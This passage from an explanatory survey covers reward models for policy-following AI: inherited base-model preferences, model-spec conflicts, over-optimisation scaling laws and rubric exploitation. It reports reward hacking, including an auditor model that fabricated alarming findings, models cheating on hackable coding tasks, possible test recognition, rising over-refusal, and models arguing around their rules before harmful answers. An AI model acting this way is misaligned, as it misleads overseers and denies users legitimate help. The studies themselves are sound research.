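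The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings, to see how much preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. With another dataset, they tried amounts from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and needed roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even with that amount, a gap remained between both models and a third, Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did.

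Two existing reward models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its preferences, so they are weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

These experiments mostly used one-word answers and small models, and the comparisons did not target the values being tested. A few hundred labels about whether stories should celebrate independence or friendship might change a reward model's preference between the two more than 100,000 general labels would. But a developer that collects labels only on violence has little reason to expect them to change what its reward model prefers on unrelated subjects. The tutoring company's stories could increasingly feature lone heroes or loyal friends, depending on which base model it chose.

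### Conflicts and gaps in the policy itself

Annotators and base models have more influence where a policy is unclear, so it helps to find those places before training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for them. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines, another AI company.

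They began with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. Other versions of each request were worded to favour one of the two values more strongly. After filtering, more than 300,000 varied scenarios remained.

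Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more. If six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial divergence across most models.

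Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and voted on each answer. All five models failed to comply clearly in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios. The rate was 5.1% where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, and 9.7% where they disagreed most.

If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, but the requests may also have been harder, or the five models may share a flaw from training. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, at least one model complied more than 90% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which cases to read, but a person still has to decide whether the rules are at fault.

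In the cases they read, the researchers found several kinds of fault in the Spec. Some were contradictions. The Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid harm. For some risky research questions, it didn't list the relevant risk, so a model could break one principle by helping or the other by refusing. Other cases involved vague terms. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that neither took "an objective point of view".

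The Spec could also be too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others only refused. The judges marked all the answers as compliant. A reward based only on compliance would score them equally, so other influences would determine whether the trained model learned to offer alternatives.

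The judges often disagreed. Pairs of them reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the outline because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. A developer that chose either model as its grader would also be choosing whether such omissions count as inaccuracies, perhaps without realising it.

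### How well the remedies are supported

The best evidence supports explicit permissions. In the CSRM test, adding one reversed most of the verdicts without retraining. The permission has to replace the ban, because CSRM's verdicts were inconsistent when a policy contained both. The test used permissions for specific categories, so it doesn't show whether a general clause such as "anything not listed is allowed" would work as well. Policy writers also have to foresee a subject before they can write a permission for it.

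There is less evidence that worked cases help. OpenAI's annotators needed them, but Mu and colleagues didn't measure how much they helped. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding examples wherever judges disagree, but they did not revise the Spec and repeat the test. One of their findings suggests that an example may not carry over to similar cases. In one of the Spec's examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. All five OpenAI models nevertheless refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, a request the researchers consider analogous. A reader could reasonably object that the essay, unlike the business plan, would have to make false medical claims, so examples also need interpretation.

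Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this problem is general. A principle doesn't specify which facts of a case matter or how to weigh it against other principles, so a longer list of principles cannot remove the need for judgement. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, as courts do. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the gap cannot be closed completely. The CSRM results suggest that one well-chosen sentence can close much of it for a particular subject.

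More preference data helps with inherited values, but Christian and colleagues used far more than most developers would collect for their own policy, and even that was not always enough. For models that read a policy, training data that varies the policy is more promising. *LPG* describes a classifier whose training examples never repeat the same list of rules. The classifier must also name the rule behind every "unsafe" verdict. This training should make a model less likely to enforce a deleted rule. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for text and images whose training changes the labels along with the policy, as CSRM's did.

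Switching to another base model replaces one set of preferences with another. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all had leanings, and the results don't identify a neutral choice. A second base model may be more useful for finding gaps. A developer could train two reward models from different bases on the same labels and look for pairs of answers they rank in opposite orders. Some disagreements would be ordinary errors, but others would probably come from questions that neither the policy nor the labels had settled, which the policy's authors could then decide.

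## How the reward signal fails as training changes the model

The biases that a reward model inherits from its base model exist before reinforcement learning starts, so a developer can search for them in advance. Other errors barely show up at that stage because they affect rare answers, and they become serious only when training makes those answers common.

Suppose the tutoring company's reward model has only one fault, which adds 0.5 to the score of any story that ends with a safety reminder. If 1% of the starting model's stories end that way, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of them, so the fault can lower accuracy on held-back pairs by at most two percentage points. But in the ideal solution to the reinforcement-learning problem with β at 0.1, the extra 0.5 multiplies the odds that a story ends with a reminder by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the share of such stories from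 1% to 60%. The reward model has not changed, but its fault now affects most of the stories it scores.

High scores come partly from quality and partly from error, and an algorithm that selects for the score selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a simple case. If the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, then an answer's expected lead over the average in true quality is

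(its lead in score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 above average is, on average, only 1 better. Selecting harder still improves quality in this case, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues observed true quality falling, so real errors must behave worse than this. One likely reason is that a reward model makes larger and more one-sided errors on answers unlike those it learned from.

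### The 2022 scaling law

Measuring over-optimisation with human judgements would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's outputs.

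For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The starting model's score counts as zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward is 1 when d is 1, and it peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.72. It then drops to 0.98 at d = 5 and reaches zero at d = 7.39, where the trained model is no better than when it started. The score from the reward model used in training keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would see no sign of the decline.

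In general, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to a distance of 4.48 and raises its height to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that the same value of a worked for reward models of every size, while b changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models could therefore withstand more optimisation, and the formula predicted roughly how much.

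They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The formula for this method is d(a − bd), which they proposed from experiments with n up to 1,000 and which then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

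More labels helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same data made no difference. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons on a new rule may therefore not have enough, though reward models built on today's stronger base models may need fewer.

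The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

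Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

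Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is smaller than log M, moving further from the starting model helps. Beyond that point the labels are the limit, and further movement risks over-optimisation. The sensible amount of divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

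The argument behind the formula treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. However the developer uses the labels, the expected gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

If p is 1%, this ceiling is 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 3.90σ with 100,000, so spending ten times as much on labelling raises it by about 20%. The formula may also explain why narrow rules are fragile. If few of the labelled answers bear on a rule, p is small for the prompts that test it, and the labels support less optimisation on those prompts than the size of the whole dataset implies.

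Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. It describes a gain that levels off, so it helps a developer decide when to stop training but doesn't predict how much damage further training would do. Like the 2022 study, this one treats the scores of another reward model as the truth. A gold model and a smaller model trained on its labels may share errors that people wouldn't make.

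### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text that no algorithm has selected for its high score. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that compared summaries of a text. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when they translated the English answers into French, Spanish and German. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, cites this drop but wrongly attributes it to replacing words in the answers at random.

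| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Changing the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as changing the prompts did. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which always changes the answers even when the prompts stay fixed.

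In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues altered random words in the answers. With lightly altered answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With badly garbled answers, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. Reinforcement learning gradually moves a model's answers away from those familiar to the reward model, so they probably pass through the overconfident range first.

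Even completely random prompts reduced the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model apparently judged the summaries largely without reference to the source texts. This weakness would do more harm under a content policy, where the same paragraph can be right for one request and wrong for another.

These tests probably understate the problem, because translation does not select for answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone. Their method ranked a translated answer as less familiar than an English one only 73% of the time, which is too unreliable for detecting unfamiliar text during training.

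The survey describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which reward models trained on easier mathematics problems still helped with harder ones. A language model trained against such a reward solved 34.0% of problems, compared with 31.4% for one trained by imitation on the full dataset. Reward models generalise less reliably across subjects. One trained on mathematics carried over fairly well to physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history.

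### Why implicit reward models transfer worse

Any fine-tuned language model can serve as a reward model without a scoring layer. Its implicit reward for answer y to prompt x is

β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

which is the quantity that the KL penalty subtracts. An answer scores high if fine-tuning has made it more likely. Developers can train this implicit reward on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, as an explicit reward model with its own scoring layer. Yet earlier studies found that implicit reward models usually transfer less well.

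Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit models' greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. The possible wordings at a given point in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so training that makes "Yes, I agree" more likely can make "Absolutely" less likely, although the two mean nearly the same.

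A small experiment shows how severe this can be. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both kinds were always right on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

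Results on ordinary data were less extreme. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers like those in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In the last row, where the subject changed instead of the wording, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored close to chance on chat and code. On mathematics problems from another source, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

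The researchers also tested a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models do badly because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but never managed to write one, so they evidently don't need to be able to write a good answer to judge it.

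For a developer with one written policy, new wording is probably the more common change, because reinforcement learning keeps changing how the model phrases answers to the same kinds of request. If the tutoring company's reward model has learned to mark down "the sword pierced his chest", it should also mark down the same injury described in gentler words. An explicit reward model seems safer for handling new wording, though its accuracy still fell by almost nine points on reworded chat.

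### Preserving the language model's representations

An explicit reward model depends on internal representations that its own training can damage. Its scoring layer starts with random weights, and fitting the rest of the model to that layer can distort features the language model had learned from far more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, counter this by keeping the original text-generating layer alongside the scoring layer and training both at once. The combined loss is

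(1 − α) × (preference loss) + α × (text-generation loss)

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the second loss rewards the model for predicting the text of the preferred answers.

With 400,000 comparisons and a base model of 2 billion parameters, the new method raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An ensemble of three ordinary reward models reached 76.8% on that test and required more computation. With only 40,000 comparisons, the new method still scored 78.7% on the unfamiliar test, while the ordinary reward model fell to 70.3%.

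The safety results suggest that the method would most benefit developers with few labels, a group that includes most who write their own policies. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and 400,000 comparisons, the method scored 85.8% on the safety part of RewardBench, slightly below the 86.7% from ordinary training. With 40,000 comparisons, it scored 83.6%, against 74.7% for ordinary training.

The regularised reward models also did better when used for optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In reinforcement learning, the gold model's score soon fell under the ordinary reward models, even as their own scores rose, but it kept rising under the regularised ones. In best-of-n sampling with the 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score reached about 1.5 with regularisation and 0.5 without it. Regularisation remained effective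 when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the ground truth was again another model's score. Preserving a base model's representations may also preserve its preferences, as with two of the reward models that Christian and colleagues examined. The resulting reward model could handle new answers better but keep more values that nobody chose.

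### How training exploits a rubric

Reward signals based on explicit criteria instead of learned preferences can also fail as training changes the model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whose medical experiments also showed how a weighted sum rewards the mere mention of an item, tracked two scores during training. Coverage was scored on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness on separate criteria that physicians wrote. Training a model with 4 billion parameters raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

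The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text. In an emergency case, the model first said to call 911 more than 2,000 characters into its answer. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

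These answers have no answer key, and a language model scored both measures, but two other checks make the decline more credible. When judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 62.6%. The trained model seems to have kept most of its medical knowledge but become much worse at putting the important advice first.

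The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged together in one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
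| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length was not the underlying cause. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning, which fits what Gao and colleagues saw in 2022. Changing how the criteria combine helped much more.

The full repair, in the last row, keeps the grouping by stage of consultation. A language model also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the whole group's credit if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. The score is still far below the untrained model's, although that model's high score came partly from cautious answers that left out much of what the criteria asked for.

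The repair went no further because the group scores are still added together. Extra material can therefore earn credit in another group, and answers still grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters. Merging everything into a single group would prevent this, but then, in about two-thirds of the sets of answers that the algorithm compares, every answer received the same reward, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. Grouping also requires a language model to rewrite every checklist before training, and the model trained this way did slightly worse than one trained on the plain sum on a research test where breadth is the goal. Asking the grader for one overall score did about as well in medicine and needs no rewriting, so a developer might try that first.

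The effect varied by subject. Under the plain sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers can't fully explain. Developers therefore can't assume that a rubric that works for one part of a policy will be safe for another.

### Comparing answers in pairs

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a study published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) found reward exploitation on a different task. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for unwanted behaviour. Their first reward scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, and their second was a yes-or-no reward on target models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had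 not established.

The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This was more robust, perhaps because the facts are the same in both investigations, so an alarming tone alone is less likely to win. After training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also ran more controlled experiments, varying one condition at a time instead of pressing the target for a confession.

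Comparison was not enough to prevent false alarms, so the researchers also had to include targets with no planted behaviour, which made up half of each batch in the best version. Similarly, the training data for OpenAI's model that refused everything had too few examples where refusal was a mistake.

The researchers can check only part of this task. They know which behaviour they planted, so they can tell whether a report names it, but they have no answer key for whether the auditor found good evidence. The failure of the yes-or-no reward suggests that even checking reports against a known answer is a weak safeguard when the quality of the investigation also matters.

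Pairwise rewards also have drawbacks. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that the number of judgements needed to compare every pair among N answers grows with N², that judges often favour an answer because of its position, and that their preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparisons also only rank answers, so the tutoring company would still need a separate check that the winner is acceptable.

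### A calibrated reward that stayed accurate

Ideally, a developer would measure the reward against the truth throughout training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) could do this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* because their task was mathematics with known answers. Their reward came from a 26-billion-parameter model that estimated how likely a solution's final answer was to be correct, without seeing the answer key. They asked the model with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities using two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, and left the reward unchanged during training.

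Over 100 training steps and 25,600 solutions, the average calibrated reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's real accuracy. Training with this reward raised accuracy on a separate set of problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost as much as training on the answer key itself, which gave 76.9%. Random rewards gave 72.8%.

Neither reward was exploited, so the study doesn't show that calibration prevented exploitation. The less calibrated reward used the ordinary token probabilities of the same underlying language model. It undervalued solutions by 9 to 13 points, and the model trained on it reached 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for the calibrated reward. That difference could be chance. A hundred steps on short mathematics problems may be a weak test of exploitation, although most of the damage from the medical rubric had occurred by step 50.

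The reward became unreliable when the problems changed. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed. The average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of solutions were correct. Correct solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. The fitted adjustment also transferred poorly to computer code, where only 74% of the solutions that the model rated above 90% were correct.

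Compliance with a written policy has no answer key, and Jiang and colleagues published no comparable check for exploitation of CSRM. A developer can approximate such a check by periodically having people who know the policy label a sample of the trained model's answers. A hundred labels would be enough to catch an error like the 11-point overestimate on hard problems, since the margin of error at a true rate of 17% would be about 7 points. Catching a 5-point error at the same true rate would take more than 200 labels. The developer would need new labels for each check because the model's answers keep changing.

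## What the trained model carries beyond the policy it was rewarded for

Even if the tutoring company checked its reward throughout training and found that every story received the score the written policy called for, it still wouldn't know what its model had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The reward was correct every time, but either behaviour would have earned it.

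At least three lessons would fit the tutoring company's rewards, and they differ only in situations that training did not include.

| Lesson | A request for a duel during training | A request about grief, which the policy doesn't mention | New information that graders reward vivid violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow these rules | Offstage duel | No guidance | Offstage duel |
| Be a careful writer for children | Offstage duel | A gentle story | Offstage duel |
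| Give the grader what it rewards | Offstage duel | Whatever seems likely to score well | Graphic duel |

Reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward, so it can't separate lessons that lead to the same answer. The starting model and the rest of its training then strongly influence which lesson the model learns, and a real model may learn a mixture of the three.

### Training on beneficial traits

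The broadest evidence for the second kind of lesson comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote difficult conversations about each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, and a low-risk workaround scores higher than a software update to the whole fleet.

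These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

The researchers then tested the trait-trained model on 53 public and internal OpenAI evaluations, which were built independently of the trait conversations and used different tasks and grading methods. The model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also complied better with OpenAI's Model Spec, although the scoring criteria described traits rather than the Spec's rules.

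In one further run, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the 5%, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. In another, they used only health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). Jagadeesh and colleagues say this transfer to unrelated subjects surprised them at first.

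The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations alone. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven when they used the trait criteria. This is encouraging for developers who tailor rewards, because changing how a small share of the data was scored had effects well outside that data.

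Part of what transferred may be general care or competence. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions, and neither test measures values. It is also unclear how far alignment is a single trait that a model could learn. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11.

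The trait-trained model also became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because it still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where both models answered. A developer with a permissive policy would need to check whether the extra refusals in everyday chats were over-refusals.

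Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, which would be closer to the third lesson. Jagadeesh and colleagues examined 16 evaluations built from real product traffic, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The gain might be smaller because the baseline already handled ordinary requests well, or because recognising tests contributed to the larger gains elsewhere. The researchers say they can't rule out the second explanation.

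### Resistance to harmful prompts and later training

The researchers also prompted both models to act as careless medical advisers. The trait-trained model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply stopped responding to prompts.

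These tests covered only clearly good and clearly bad instructions. The film studio's policy is legitimate but resembles a harmful one because it calls for cruelty and bloodshed. A model that is hard to steer towards harm might also be hard to steer towards the studio's policy, but the study doesn't test this.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how far scores fell.

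| Evaluation | Fall for a model without reinforcement learning | Fall for the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model on the first evaluation, but its answers on other subjects worsened much less. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so this resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

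### The open replication

OpenAI did not publish its training environments or data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own conversations and combined them with openly available tasks, such as medical exam questions. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, for 100 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of about 51,000 answers, which is a small run for a leading lab.

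The main results held for this model. It improved on trait conversations in domains left out of its training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to steer with harmful personas. But the effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons. Their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything new, and newer models may have had less room to improve. Either would limit how much a developer could expect to gain by copying the method. If newer models already behave well on these benchmarks, a few hundred generic scenarios about honesty may not address their remaining faults, such as a preference specific to one company's policy.

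### Matching conduct to a stated rule

A developer could also ask the trained model which rule it follows, but its answer may not match what it does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stated that it would not produce discriminatory content and then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

Their method trains the model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself to agree. The model describes how it handles a category of requests, such as those that seek hate speech. It also answers a request from that category without seeing the description. The same language model, prompted to judge from several ethical viewpoints, acts as a jury and scores whether the answer complies with the description. Reinforcement learning can then reward either answers that fit the description ("behaviour training") or descriptions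 that fit the answers ("explanation training").

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. They trained a model to simulate 100 biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own simulated flips. On ten coins left out of the explanation training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model that had been told the true biases of the other 90 coins scored about the same. Ten coins make a small test, but the model had evidently learned something about reporting its own behaviour that went beyond the coins used in the explanation training.

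For safety rules, the researchers trained on 756 requests from eight of ten categories. They held back 84 other requests from those eight to test generalisation to new requests under a familiar principle, and the remaining two categories to test generalisation to new kinds of request. On held-out requests, explanation training raised an outside model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

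A model's statements can match its conduct even when its conduct doesn't comply with the developer's policy. Pres and colleagues note that a model could refuse every prompt containing the word "bomb" and report that it does, which would be consistent but unhelpful to a child studying the Second World War. Explanation training can also produce agreement by making the rule more permissive. The method is still useful to someone with a written policy, who can compare a rule that predicts the model's behaviour with the policy line by line. If the tutoring company's model gives its rule as avoiding swords, the company can tell that the model has learned the wrong rule.

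### A constitution followed by rewards for breaking it

In the OpenAI study, the later harmful training used examples of bad advice. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens when the reward itself favours breaking the rules. They wrote a five-rule constitution for gpt-oss-20b, under which the model should avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses to six others. The last two rules make it easy to tell whether the constitution has had any effect, since the original model had neither preference.

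Training on the constitution had three stages:

- The model trained on synthetic documents that described its rules in various settings.
- It then answered questions with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that followed the rules, removed the constitution from the instructions, and trained the model on what remained.
- Finally, it had 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer against the constitution.

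After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It gave fewer harmful answers and cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with exploitable scoring, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". But on programming tasks that could be solved only by cheating, it cheated about as often as the original model.

In the first two stages, the model learned honesty from the constitution and lied less on a test called MASK. Surprisingly, the judge's reward in the third stage returned lying almost to its original rate, even though the judge was enforcing the whole constitution, including its rule on honesty. The constitution questions may not have resembled MASK's, or the judge may have missed the kind of lying that MASK detects.

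Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded two kinds of misbehaviour. In the first, the model was rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, but was still meant to refuse ordinary harmful requests. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded compliance with the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%.

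A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was slowed by about as much, so the delay must have come from some more general effect of the earlier training.

The constitution changed how the models reasoned, and they learned its rules well enough to argue around them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Putting the constitution back in the constitution-trained models' instructions still left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

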